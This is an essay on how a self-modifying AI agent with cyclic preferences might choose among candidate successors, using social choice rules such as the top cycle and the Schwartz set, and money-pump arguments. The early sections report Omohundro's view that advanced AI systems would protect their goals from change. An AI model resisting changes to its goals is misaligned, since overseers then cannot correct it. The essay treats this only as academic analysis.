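# Choosing from a menu of possible successors when preferences are cyclic

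## Why does a cycle leave an agent with no best successor?

A self-modifying agent can change the program that governs its later behaviour, or build another agent to take over from it. Whatever acts in its place afterwards is its successor. Choosing a successor is in most respects an ordinary choice, in which the agent has preferences over a menu of options. But preferences can be cyclic. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no best option among the three, because for each option there is another it prefers.

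The same pattern occurs in elections. Students of voting have known since the eighteenth century that one majority can prefer Ann to Bob, another Bob to Carol, and a third Carol to Ann. Social choice theory, the field that studies collective decisions, has several rules for choosing a set of acceptable options when no option beats all the others. The best known are the top cycle, the Schwartz set and the uncovered set. These rules need only a list of options and the result of every pairwise comparison, so they can also be applied to a single agent with cyclic preferences.

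### Successors and menus

Most discussion of self-modification starts from an agent with consistent preferences. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would come to represent their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and would protect that function from change. A goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it, so an agent that judges a rewrite by its present goal will usually reject rewrites that alter the goal. In his *AGI-08 Talk* of March 2008, Omohundro allowed three unusual exceptions. In one, an agent adopts a desire for retribution, even when retaliating would harm it, and reveals this desire to deter an opponent.

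*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. In its model, each action $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$ combines something the agent does to the world with the policy (a complete rule for acting) it will follow at the next step. The agent therefore picks a successor at every step, even if it usually picks itself. Its choice depends on how it scores the future. An agent that uses its successor's utility function does best by installing one that returns 1 for everything. An agent that ignores that its successor will act differently has no reason to care which successor it gets, and may damage itself by accident. An agent avoids both problems only if it predicts what its successor will really do and scores the result by its present utility function, $u_1$. If such an agent starts out optimal, every policy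 it moves to also acts optimally by $u_1$, at least along the course of events that actually occurs.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent makes no instrumental mistake by abandoning a goal, because by the time the goal goes unmet the agent no longer has it. A critic in an online discussion of the paper answers with the example of a painter, Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the critic says, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and gives up the means to get one. That answer works for any agent whose present preferences concern how the future goes, which is the kind of agent Omohundro had in mind.

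Suppose such an agent prefers outcome a to outcome b, b to c, and c to a. A utility function for these preferences would need $u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a)$, which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The agent therefore has no $u_1$, and the instruction to pick the successor with the highest expected $u_1$ is undefined. Omohundro's talk gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and that drives in circles, using up its time and energy. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for such flaws in itself and remove them if that didn't require giving up too much. To remove the cycle, the agent must choose among several possible successors without it, but it has only its cyclic preferences to choose with.

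Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. In *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015), Stuart Armstrong describes how an agent that violates transitivity can lose resources for no gain, which puts pressure on it to change. The pressure grows with the number of related decisions it faces. Armstrong sketches two ways for an idealised agent to respond. It could keep a record of its past decisions and depart from its preferences whenever following them would make it lose. Or, instead of deciding case by case, it could modify itself through an "ultra choice", a single choice from the very large menu of all possible decision algorithms, based on the expected consequences of each.

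Armstrong remarks that problems of transitivity need not arise when there is only one choice to make. This seems half right. Nobody can lead an agent through a cycle of choices if it chooses only once. But the agent still has to compare the algorithms by their consequences, and if it prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, then its preferences among the algorithms that lead to a, b and c are cyclic too. Armstrong does not say how the agent would settle that comparison, and goes on to ask which stable preferences a real agent, with limited memory and computing power, would converge to.

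A real agent could not survey all algorithms, so a short list is closer to practice. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe a pattern that many current systems follow, in which an agent proposes a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new model checkpoint, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. They prove that when programs are unrestricted, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. If there are finitely many proposals and the evaluation of each is bounded, a gate can check them one by one and accept exactly those that improve the score from that evaluation. Because their model defines an improvement as a candidate with a higher score, its preferences cannot form a cycle. Cycles can arise when an agent instead compares its candidates two at a time.

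### How preferences come to run in a circle

For these rules, an agent prefers x to y, or x "beats" y, if the agent takes x when x and y are the only options. If the agent is never indifferent between two options, its menu is what Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, and others call a tournament, a finite set of options in which exactly one of each pair beats the other. A round-robin competition without draws has the same structure. A cycle is a sequence of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

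An agent can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose it judges outcomes by speed, reliability and cost, treats the three criteria as equally important, and knows only how each criterion ranks the outcomes. Speed ranks a first, then b, then c. Reliability ranks them b, c, a. Cost ranks them c, a, b. If the agent prefers whichever of two outcomes wins on more criteria, it prefers a to b (on speed and cost), b to c (on speed and reliability), and c to a (on reliability and cost). The cycle comes only from combining the criteria by majority vote, since each criterion's ranking has no cycle.

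Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), use the same three rankings for a novice who wants to buy a computer and follows the majority of consumer publications. They also report an experiment from May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). May asked 62 college students to choose between potential marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, with rankings arranged to produce a cycle under majority rule. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, all in the direction that majority rule predicts. If inattention had caused these cycles, some of them should have gone the other way. Still, the choices were hypothetical, and the other 45 students gave rankings without a cycle, 21 of them by intelligence alone, from most to least. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people who notice a cycle in their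 own choices are more inclined to start trading one criterion off against another.

Demanding a bigger majority does not solve the problem. If one option beats another on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, it is hard not to call it better. But with twelve options, each criterion could rank them in the same circular order, starting from a different option. Option 1 then beats option 2 on eleven criteria, option 2 beats option 3 on eleven, and so on until option 12 beats option 1 on eleven.

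Cycles can also arise without voting among criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky in which an employer hires the more intelligent of two candidates, but treats IQ differences of less than three points as noise and in that case hires the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and no years of experience, respectively. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence. (The published example gives the third candidate an IQ of 120, which on a strict reading breaks the cycle, because the third is then three points above the second and wins on intelligence.) An agent that compares successors by measured performance, and knows the measurements are noisy, could easily end up using a similar rule.

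### A menu of six successors

Take an agent that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and that judges every successor by the outcome the successor will bring about. It has designs for three successors with orderly preferences:

- A ranks the outcomes a, b, c, and will bring about a.
- B ranks them b, c, a, and will bring about b.
- C ranks them c, a, b, and will bring about c.

These are the earlier rankings by speed, reliability and cost, so each design is what the agent would become if it ranked the options by one criterion alone. Each keeps two of the agent's three preferences. A drops the preference for c over a, B drops a over b, and C drops b over c. The number of preferences kept therefore gives no reason to favour any of them. The agent's pairwise choices do favour some designs over others, but they form a cycle: A beats B because a beats b, B beats C because b beats c, and C beats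 A because c beats a.

The menu does not include the agent's present self, because an unchanged agent would still have to choose among a, b and c at some point. The outcome of staying unchanged therefore depends on the rule the agent is looking for.

The remaining three designs on the menu are poorer. A-minus is a wasteful copy of A. It has the same preferences as A and brings about the same outcome, but the agent wastes a little of some resource it cares about, such as computing power, when building it. B-minus is a wasteful copy of B. D brings about a fourth outcome, which the agent likes less than every other option, including the wasteful copies.

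A-minus loses to A, and B-minus loses to B. Against everything else, the copies fare as their originals do. There is a good argument for part of this. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson, who calls a wasteful copy a "souring", argues that if an agent strictly prefers A to B, it must prefer A by some margin, so some amount of waste, perhaps tiny, leaves A-minus still ahead of B. The claim that C beats A-minus does not follow from C beating A and A beating A-minus, because that inference uses transitivity, which this agent's preferences lack. Gustafsson calls the preference for C over A-minus plausible and assumes it. The example does the same, by assuming that wasting resources never turns a losing option into a winning one.

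With six options there are fifteen comparisons. Each cell names the winner.

| | B | C | A-minus | B-minus | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | C | A | A | A |
| **B** | | B | A-minus | B | B |
| **C** | | | C | B-minus | C |
| **A-minus** | | | | A-minus | A-minus |
| **B-minus** | | | | | B-minus |

A maximal option is one that nothing on the menu beats. A tournament can have at most one, because one of any two options beats the other. This menu has none, because C beats A, A beats B and A-minus, B beats C and B-minus, and every other option beats D. A comes closest, with four wins and one defeat. Under the familiar rule that Gustafsson calls "maximization", an agent may choose an option if and only if it prefers no other available option. The rule therefore permits none of these options, although the agent has to take one.

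Comparing the designs two at a time and keeping the winner doesn't produce a best successor either. If the agent never permanently discards the losers, Bar-Hillel and Margalit note, the comparisons can go on forever. If it does discard them, the order of comparison can decide the result. Among A, B and C alone, whichever design is left out of the first comparison wins. On the full menu, an agent that starts with A and then considers C, B, A-minus, B-minus and D in that order finishes with A-minus, the wasteful copy of A, even though A was also on the menu.

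The standard money pump exploits the same comparisons. Someone offers the agent the plan for C in exchange for the plan for A, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then trades C for B, and B for A-minus. The agent ends up with A-minus, when it could have kept A and wasted nothing.

This works only if the successors are still plans. Once the agent has become C, it has C's ranking, on which b comes last, so it will refuse to become B. Gustafsson doesn't find the standard version very convincing anyway, since an agent that knows about all three offers in advance can reason back from the last one. It sees that accepting B would lead to A-minus, which it likes less than C, so it takes C and stops there. The exploiter gets nothing, but the agent has settled on a successor it likes less than B.

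The agent needs a choice rule, a function that gives for every menu a non-empty set of acceptable options, called the choice set. Brandt's "tournament solution" is a choice rule that meets two further conditions. The choice set must include a maximal option if there is one, and it may depend only on the pattern of wins and losses, not on the options' names. If the menu held only A, B and C, a rule meeting these conditions would have to accept all three, because each has the same position in the cycle. The wasteful copies and D break that symmetry, so different rules can give different choice sets. But any successor that a rule accepts from the menu of six is beaten by some other successor.

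## Can it be rational to choose an option that another beats?

Many philosophers and economists hold that a rational agent never takes an option while preferring another on the menu. If they are right, no choice rule can help with the menu of six, because the agent ought not to choose any successor the rule could select.

### Does the agent freeze?

Economists call the simplest form of this worry the indecisiveness argument. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, imagine someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A and has to choose from all three. This person freezes because they find a better alternative to each option. They may then re-evaluate their preferences, and probably change them until the cycle is gone.

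An agent that is already choosing among ways to change its preferences can't avoid the problem by changing them. Its preferences don't force it to freeze either, since it can take A while preferring C. If it likes being stuck even less than it likes D, then it also prefers an alternative to freezing.

Rubinstein and Segal want to limit the argument. An agent has more reason to drop a procedure the more often the procedure leaves it undecided, so they calculate how often random procedures produce a cycle. In "random sampling", the agent compares two options by drawing one result from each and preferring the higher, with fresh draws for every comparison. They prove that the chance of a cycle among three options is never more than 8/27, or about 30%. Their worst case is easy to restate as test scores for three successors:

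- A scores 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.
- B scores 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3.
- C always scores 2.

A outscores B with probability 5/9, B outscores C with probability 2/3, and C outscores A with probability 2/3. The chance that all three happen is $\frac{5}{9}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{20}{81}$. The chance of the reverse cycle is $\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{81}$, and the two add up to 8/27.

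The bound rises to 1/3 if the agent instead has several rankings and draws one at random for each comparison. The rankings by speed, reliability and cost reach that bound if the agent draws each equally often. If the agent samples scores but remembers the latest draw for the next comparison, the bound falls to 1/4.

These figures offer limited reassurance because they apply only to three options. Rubinstein and Segal show that with many equally good options, a cycle through all of them becomes almost certain. Even with six options, if every comparison is an independent coin toss, the chance that one option beats all the others is only 6/32. More testing doesn't necessarily prevent cycles. In the example with test scores, an agent that repeats each comparison many times and goes by the usual winner will almost certainly settle on A over B, B over C and C over A, although all three successors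 have an average score of 2. This cycle is stable, and Rubinstein and Segal accept that the indecisiveness argument always applies to deterministic procedures that produce stable cycles.

### One choice from the whole menu

The standard money pump needs a series of trades, and critics have long replied that the agent could see what was coming and stop, or could plan its trades in advance. In 2013 Gustafsson offered an argument without any trades. It uses the story in which the money pump first appeared, from a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A certain Mr. S can become a full professor at $5,000 (a), an associate professor at $5,500 (b) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (c). He prefers a to b and b to c for the prestige, but c to a for the money. In the original, the department head charges him for each move from one post to the next. In Gustafsson's version, the head simply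 offers him all three posts at once. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Mr. S prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.
2. He must take exactly one of the three.
3. His preferences between pairs still hold when all three are on offer, so whichever post he takes, he prefers another that he could have had.
4. It is irrational to choose an option while preferring another available one.
5. Preferences that force someone to choose irrationally are themselves irrational.

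It follows that Mr. S's preferences are irrational. Nobody exploits him, and better planning would not help, so the usual replies to the money pump do not apply. Gustafsson claimed only that if the money-pump argument is sound, so is this simpler one. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces the idea back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1964 thought that cyclic preferences were a plain contradiction. Tullock argued that if someone with such preferences is asked which of the three options they prefer, any answer will conflict with one of the preferences they claimed to have.

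### Reasons to live with a cycle

Mr. S's preferences don't look foolish, and several writers think that a reflective person could keep them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that transitivity is a compelling requirement but deny that it always overrides others. They classify the contexts in which sensible people have cyclic preferences according to what justifies the rule that produces the cycle.

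Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three classes of choice in which cycling can be justified. In the first, the justification is moral. A benevolent dictator who wants to give the people the programme they would have chosen has as much reason as they do to follow the majority, and will cycle when the majority does. In the second, it is practical, usually because the options have several attributes and the chooser has no good way to trade one off against another. In the third, the value of the option one takes depends on which options one rejects, as in certain competitions. They argue that the money pump does not apply to this third class.

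The agent with three designs is one of the practical cases, which vary in quality. In one of Bar-Hillel and Margalit's examples, three students are considered for a scholarship. Student X has an A in English and a B in mathematics, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in mathematics and a B in history. Experiments have found that people give more weight to a subject when both candidates have a mark in it. A judge with this habit prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history, and Z to X on mathematics. But a judge who compares all three files at once sees that every student has one A and one B. If the subjects matter equally, the sensible verdict is a tie, and the cycle came from comparing the files two at a time. An agent could make the same mistake by comparing each pair of successors on the tests they have in common.

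Mongin (2000) gives a sturdier defence in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, based on the order in which an agent combines and compares attributes. Standard decision theory first combines each option's attributes into one value and then compares the values, which rules out cycles. An agent can instead compare the options attribute by attribute and then combine the differences. This can produce cycles, but Mongin thinks it has real advantages. If one option is better on every attribute, the agent never has to decide how much speed is worth how much reliability. If neither is, the agent can at least postpone that decision until it knows how much the options differ on each attribute. The method also resembles deliberation, in which people go through the arguments for and against before they judge.

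Mongin concludes that cyclic choices are often "weakly rational", meaning that at least one ordinary notion of rationality recommends them. They would be "strongly rational" if every such notion recommended them, which Mongin doesn't think anyone can show. The defence also covers only choices between two options. Mongin says that if Mr. S had all three posts in front of him, he would have a strong reason not to choose any of them, but an agent that has to take one of the six successors doesn't have that option.

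Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further. Baumann's example is Fred, who is deciding on lunch. Spaghetti for $4 seems better to him than pizza for $2, because two dollars hardly matter. A saltimbocca for $6 seems better than the spaghetti for the same reason. But four dollars do matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann gives each comparison a number for taste and a number for money, and Fred prefers the second option to the first when the sum is positive:

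| Change | Taste | Money | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Baumann says Fred could not be more rational, given that he cares about two things and that the weight he gives a price difference is not proportional to its size. This seems too generous. Going from $2 to $6 costs four dollars whether Fred does it in one step or two, yet he gives that increase a weight of 0.799 in one step and 0.002 in two. If someone pointed this out, he might well change his mind. The agent that weighs speed, reliability and cost equally has no such error to correct, because it knows only how the options rank on each criterion.

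### What a preference between two options settles

Suppose, then, that some cycles are respectable when the agent chooses between two options at a time. Gustafsson's argument still needs those preferences to carry over to the choice from three. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, shows where a defender can object. Let $W(Y)$ be the set of options that the agent judges worthy of choice from a menu $Y$. To prefer A to B is then to judge that only A is worthy of choice when the menu is A and B. A cycle consists of three such judgments:

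$$W(\{A,B\})=\{A\},\quad W(\{B,C\})=\{B\},\quad W(\{A,C\})=\{C\}.$$

None of them refers to the menu of three. To conclude from them that $W(\{A,B,C\})$ is empty, one must also assume that an option is worthy of choice only if nothing on the menu beats it. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if some of its members are worthy of choice from the whole set, and "vicious" if none is.

Suppose three horses race on ground that is equally likely to be in any of three conditions. They finish in the order ABC in the first condition, BCA in the second, and CAB in the third. If only two horses run, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so a sensible bettor's preferences form a cycle. But if all three run, each wins with probability 1/3, and the bettor has no reason to prefer any of them. Mongin, who takes the example from Blyth, sees no paradox, because the bettor faces different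 contests.

Gustafsson anticipated an objection along these lines and replied that it doesn't matter which post Mr. S would choose, since he has to choose one and will prefer another whichever he chooses. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that forcing Mr. S to choose guarantees a bad choice by his own standards only if his preferences between pairs are the right way to judge a choice from three.

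Levy supports this with John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, climbing to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative were climbing, but choosing Rome over the Alps looks cultured. Offered all three, Maurice can happily go to Rome. One could answer that he never had a cycle, because staying at home when he could have climbed is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Levy replies, following Broome, that if one could always split options like this, nobody could ever have cyclic preferences, and a requirement to avoid them would rule nothing out. So in some cases, he concludes, the agent ought to treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Even then, Levy says, the agent may see an option differently when turning down two others instead of one.

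That last step is hard to accept. If the agent doesn't care whether it rejects A or B, why would it care about rejecting both? The agent with the six successors judges A by the outcome a, which is the same whichever other designs go unused, so it doesn't have Maurice's reason. Even if an option's value does depend on the alternatives, that may not justify a cycle. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that on the most plausible readings such dependence is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity.

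The agent has another reason, which doesn't require any option to change. When only A and C are on the menu, its only relevant preference is for C over A. Adding B brings in two more preferences, for B over C and for A over B. Anyone who rejects A because C beats it must, by the same reasoning, reject C because B beats it, and B because A beats it. It doesn't seem absurd to conclude that all three are equally acceptable from the full menu, even though only C is acceptable from the pair.

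Levy notes that Gustafsson's argument would succeed given a fairly weak consistency condition, known as alpha or contraction consistency. It requires an option that is acceptable from a menu to remain acceptable from any smaller menu that contains it. If A is acceptable from A, B and C, then alpha makes A acceptable from A and C, but the agent accepts only C from that pair. A similar contradiction follows if B or C is acceptable from the full menu, so anyone who allows a choice from the cycle has to give up alpha.

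Mongin would object. He compares alpha with another condition, beta, which requires that if two options are both acceptable from a smaller menu, then a larger menu can't make one acceptable and not the other. Mongin could think of no choice function that satisfies beta and violates alpha without some inconsistency. But accepting all three members of a cycle violates alpha and trivially satisfies beta, since no pair has two acceptable options. The horse race seems to be an innocent case of this pattern. It gives the defender an answer to Mongin, but not a decisive one, because it works only if betting on A against B counts as the same option as betting on A against the field.

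### Is it irrational to take a beaten option?

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that Mr. S has cyclic preferences when he makes a single choice. Piper assumes that people reveal their preferences by choosing. If Mr. S chooses once, from all three posts, the post he takes is the one he most prefers, and nothing he has done reveals a cycle. If he revealed a cycle earlier, he has chosen on several occasions, and the argument is about a sequence of choices after all.

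This depends on a very strict reading of "preference". On Rabinowicz's account, an agent can judge now which option in each of three pairs would be worthy of choice, without having faced any of the pairs. In this sense, the agent with the six designs has its fifteen pairwise preferences before it builds anything. Piper also doesn't defend keeping a cycle, since Piper thinks cyclic preferences are inconsistent and therefore irrational. Piper's complaint is only that a single choice can't show the inconsistency.

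Baumann would not use the defence from the menu of three either. Baumann thinks preference is essentially a relation between two options, and that people build any preferences among three out of preferences between pairs. This answers Tullock, because someone with cyclic preferences can truthfully say that they prefer none of the three to both of the others. But a defender who follows Baumann can't appeal to a separate judgment about the whole menu, and so has to deny that it is always irrational to take an option while preferring another.

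In 1972, Thomas Schwartz denied that rational choice needs a maximum. He had already proposed a rule, which *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out, that permits some choice from every finite menu, even when the preferences on it form a cycle. An agent that follows such a rule sees no mistake in taking A when C beats A and B beats C. Calling this a mistake because the agent preferred C and could have chosen it only repeats the premise in dispute. The premise is appealing largely because, on ordinary menus, an agent that ignores the best option gives up something better and gains nothing. In a cycle, an agent that switched to an option it preferred would make the same supposed mistake again, because another option beats that one too.

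Gustafsson's later work does not rely on the premise. When *Money-Pump Arguments* considers an agent that chooses among whole plans, it replaces maximization with a rule that gives agents with cyclic preferences something to choose. Its main case against such preferences rests on sequences of offers that exploit even agents with foresight. These sequences do not show that it is irrational to choose a beaten option in a single choice.

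Another way out of the argument is to accept that Mr. S chooses irrationally but deny that his preferences are to blame. Baumann similarly says that the money pump shows at most that an agent can fall into irrationality that is blameless and unavoidable. If every option in a situation can be wrong, a bad choice doesn't prove that the preferences behind it were bad. On this view, the agent is blameless but still has no acceptable successor to choose.

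Baumann's more practical advice is that an agent in a cycle should just pick an option, because it has good reason to take one even though the theory of rationality doesn't determine which. Levy likewise suggests that Mr. S could settle on a post at random. This works well enough among A, B and C, but not on the menu of six, where the wasteful copies are also in cycles. A-minus beats B, B beats C, and C beats A-minus. B-minus beats C, C beats A, and A beats B-minus. Every successor except D belongs to some cycle, so an agent that picks at random from those five takes a wasteful copy two times in five. Anyone who defends choosing a beaten option therefore needs a rule for which beaten options are acceptable, and a reason why losing to C should not disqualify A when losing to A disqualifies A-minus.

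## Which successors do the top cycle and the Schwartz set keep?

The top cycle and the Schwartz set are permissive. On the menu of six successors, both keep A, B, C and the two wasteful copies, A-minus and B-minus, and drop only D. There are still serious arguments for both rules, and a small addition to the top cycle removes the copies.

### The smallest set that beats everything else

A non-empty set of options is dominating if each member beats every option outside the set. The whole menu is always dominating, since nothing lies outside it. The top cycle is the smallest dominating set. If each of two dominating sets had a member that the other lacked, those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So one of any two dominating sets contains the other, and a finite menu has a smallest one that lies inside all the rest.

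A dominating set must include everything that beats one of its members. If it includes A, it must include C, which beats A. It must then also include B and B-minus, which beat C, and A-minus, which beats B. Starting from any of the other four leads to the same five successors. All five beat D, so D is left out.

Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note in *Tournament Solutions* that this set is also called the Smith set or GETCHA. They also give an equivalent description, in which the top cycle consists of the options that reach every other option on the menu. An option x reaches y if there is a chain from x to y in which each option beats the next. A-minus loses to A, but it beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so A-minus reaches A in three steps. B-minus reaches A in two, because it beats C directly. D beats nothing, so it is not in the top cycle.

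The two descriptions agree in a tournament. An option outside the smallest dominating set can't reach one inside it, because some step in the chain would require an outside option to beat an inside one, and none does. Every option x inside the set reaches all the others. If it didn't, each option that x doesn't reach would beat x and everything x reaches, since otherwise x would reach it too. The unreached options would then form a dominating set without x, which is impossible because every dominating set contains the smallest one, and so contains x.

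The chains also give a fast way to compute the top cycle. A strongly connected component is a largest possible group of options that all reach one another. In a tournament the components form a strict order. If a member of one component beats a member of another, then all its fellow members do as well, because a single win in the opposite direction would let the two groups reach each other and merge them. The algorithm has three steps:

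1. Draw an arrow from each option to every option that it beats.
2. Sort the options into strongly connected components, for which Brandt and colleagues suggest a standard method such as Tarjan's algorithm.
3. Return the component that beats all the others.

For the six successors, the components are {A, B, C, A-minus, B-minus} and {D}. The time needed to find the components grows in proportion to the number of pairwise comparisons. A thousand successors would need 499,500 comparisons, which a computer can process almost instantly. Making the comparisons would probably take far more work than finding the top cycle.

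On a small menu, one can find the top cycle without the arrows. Every member of the top cycle has more wins than any option outside it, so the option with the most wins must be a member. One can start with that option and keep adding any option that beats one already in the set. Here A has the most wins, four. C beats A, B and B-minus beat C, and A-minus beats B. The process stops there because D beats none of them.

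### When the agent is indifferent

So far the agent has had a strict preference between any two successors. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, meaning that the agent would take either if those two were the only options. Nothing beats A, so an ordinary maximizer would choose it, but the top cycle keeps all three. A alone is not a dominating set because A doesn't beat C, and A and C together are not one because C doesn't beat B. Only the whole menu qualifies. In the chain definition of the top cycle, a tie counts as a link in both directions, so C reaches A through the tie, and B reaches A through C.

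The Schwartz set, which Thomas Schwartz proposed as a replacement for maximization, handles this case differently. It is built from non-empty sets of options whose members no outside option beats. The members need not beat every outside option themselves. The Schwartz set is the union of all such sets that contain no smaller set of the same kind. In the example, {A} is such a set because nothing beats A. Neither {B} nor {C} is, and every larger set of this kind contains A, so the Schwartz set is {A}.

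Without ties, the two rules keep the same options, since an outside option that doesn't beat a member must lose to it. Ties can also produce several smallest sets. If A and B tie and both beat C, then {A} and {B} each qualify, so the Schwartz set keeps both A and B.

If the agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, the Schwartz set consists of exactly the maximal options. The top cycle lacks this attractive property. Without a cycle, any set whose members are unbeaten by outside options has a member that no other member beats either. That member is maximal on the whole menu, and it alone forms a set that no outside option beats into. The smallest such sets are therefore the single maximal options, and the Schwartz set is their union.

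This matters for an agent that ignores small differences. Suppose three successors score 92, 90 and 88 on a test, and the agent treats a gap of three points or less as noise. Then 92 beats 88 and the other two pairs tie. There is no cycle, so the Schwartz set keeps only the maximal options, 92 and 90. The top cycle also keeps 88, because 88 ties with 90 and 90 ties with 92. It seems wrong to accept 88 when the agent clearly prefers 92 and nothing beats 92. An agent with many ties has good reason to use the Schwartz set instead.

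### Why accept a whole cycle?

Both rules come from the study of voting, where nobody expects a majority to have coherent preferences, so an individual agent needs some reason to adopt them. In *Choice functions and hard choices*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2021) offer one based on deliberation. They call a menu a hard choice if the agent can't justify choosing anything from it, and deny that a cycle is enough to make a choice hard. Their example, from a 1977 article by Rajat Deb, has three options in a cycle, all of which beat a fourth. Following Schwartz and Deb, they suggest that the agent can consider chains of preferences as well as direct ones. Each of the three is then preferred to every other option, either directly or through a chain, and the agent can justify choosing any of them.

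One might object that if chains are a good guide, the agent should have had transitive preferences from the start. Van Hees and colleagues concede that it is more rational for the agent to use the chains, but deny that violating transitivity is irrational in itself. Their proposal leaves the original preferences in place, so an agent offered only A and C still takes C. The agent treats A and C as equally acceptable only when B or B-minus is also on the menu and completes a chain from A to C.

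They allow that some choices are hard, but they attribute the difficulty to gaps in an agent's preferences, not to cycles. An agent has a gap when it cannot choose between x and y offered alone, whereas in a tie it would be content with either. If there is a gap between x and y, no chain connects them, and no third option reaches both, then nothing on the menu reaches everything else.

Georges Bordes gave another defence in 1976, which Brandt and Dong explain in modern terms in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022). Bordes thought that rational choices from large menus should depend positively on choices between two options. His condition is that if an agent choosing from a menu accepts any option from a smaller menu contained in it, the agent must also accept everything it would accept from the smaller menu alone. When the smaller menu has two options, this means that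 an agent that accepts one option must also accept any option on the larger menu that beats it.

Bordes's condition leaves little freedom on the menu of six, even though it sounds modest to say that anything the agent prefers to a good enough successor is also good enough. An agent that accepts A must accept C, which beats A, then B and B-minus, which beat C, and then A-minus, which beats B. An agent that accepts D must accept all six. So the only choice sets that satisfy the condition are the five successors in the top cycle and the whole menu. Brandt and Dong prove more generally that, among all rules that agree with the agent's pairwise preferences and meet Bordes's condition, the top cycle always keeps the fewest options.

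Economists usually test an individual's choices for consistency with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if an agent accepts x when y is available, it must also accept x whenever it accepts y from a menu containing both. The top cycle violates this axiom because it accepts A from the menu of A, B and C, but not from the menu of A and C. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, therefore propose a weaker axiom, under which an agent that accepts x and rejects y from one menu may not accept y and reject x from another.

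Under the weaker axiom, an agent may reject A when the only alternative is C and accept both when B is also present, because it never selects A while rejecting C. The agent may not select A alone from the menu of six, since it would then reject C in favor of A after doing the opposite when those were the only two options. A rule that picks the successor with the most wins therefore violates the axiom, since A has four wins and C has three. The agent also may not select B and reject A-minus, because it selects A-minus and rejects B when those are the only two options. Here too, an agent that accepts any member of the top cycle must accept all of them.

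Ehlers and Sprumont show exactly which rules satisfy their axiom. Under these rules, the agent picks a threshold option from each menu and accepts it along with every option that reaches it, where a tie can again serve as a link. The agent accepts all six successors if the threshold is D, and the five in the top cycle otherwise. Further simple axioms rule out low thresholds and leave only the top cycle of a fixed tournament. This gives an individual agent a reason to use the top cycle that has nothing to do with voting, but the reason is only as strong as the case for banning reversals. An agent might well object that seeing the whole menu can reveal that A is a better compromise than C.

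John Duggan took a different approach in 2007. If cycles leave the agent without a maximal option, it can set aside just enough of its strict preferences to remove every cycle, so that restoring any one of them would bring a cycle back. There are usually many ways to remove the cycles, and Duggan's procedure accepts every option that is unbeaten under the remaining preferences in at least one of them. In a tournament, the result is again the top cycle.

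The agent can put A-minus on top, for example, by setting aside four preferences: A over A-minus, C over A-minus, A over B, and A over B-minus. The remaining preferences fit the ranking A-minus, B, B-minus, C, A, D. Restoring any one of the four would create a cycle, so none of the deletions is redundant. The agent could also remove every cycle by setting aside only two preferences, C over A and C over A-minus, which would put A on top. Duggan's procedure gives that solution no priority, because the number of preferences set aside isn't one of its criteria.

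With ties, Duggan's procedure can keep more than the Schwartz set and less than the top cycle. Suppose A, B and C form the usual cycle, and another successor, E, beats B and ties with A and C. The Schwartz set is {E}, because nothing beats E and E reaches every other successor through a chain of strict wins. The top cycle keeps all four, because the ties connect A and C to E. Duggan's procedure keeps E, A and C. It drops B because the preference for E over B lies on no cycle of strict preferences, so the agent never has a reason to set that preference aside. This may be the most sensible of the three answers, because A and C lose only to options in their own cycle, whereas B also loses to E, which it cannot reach through any chain of strict wins.

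### The problem of wasteful copies

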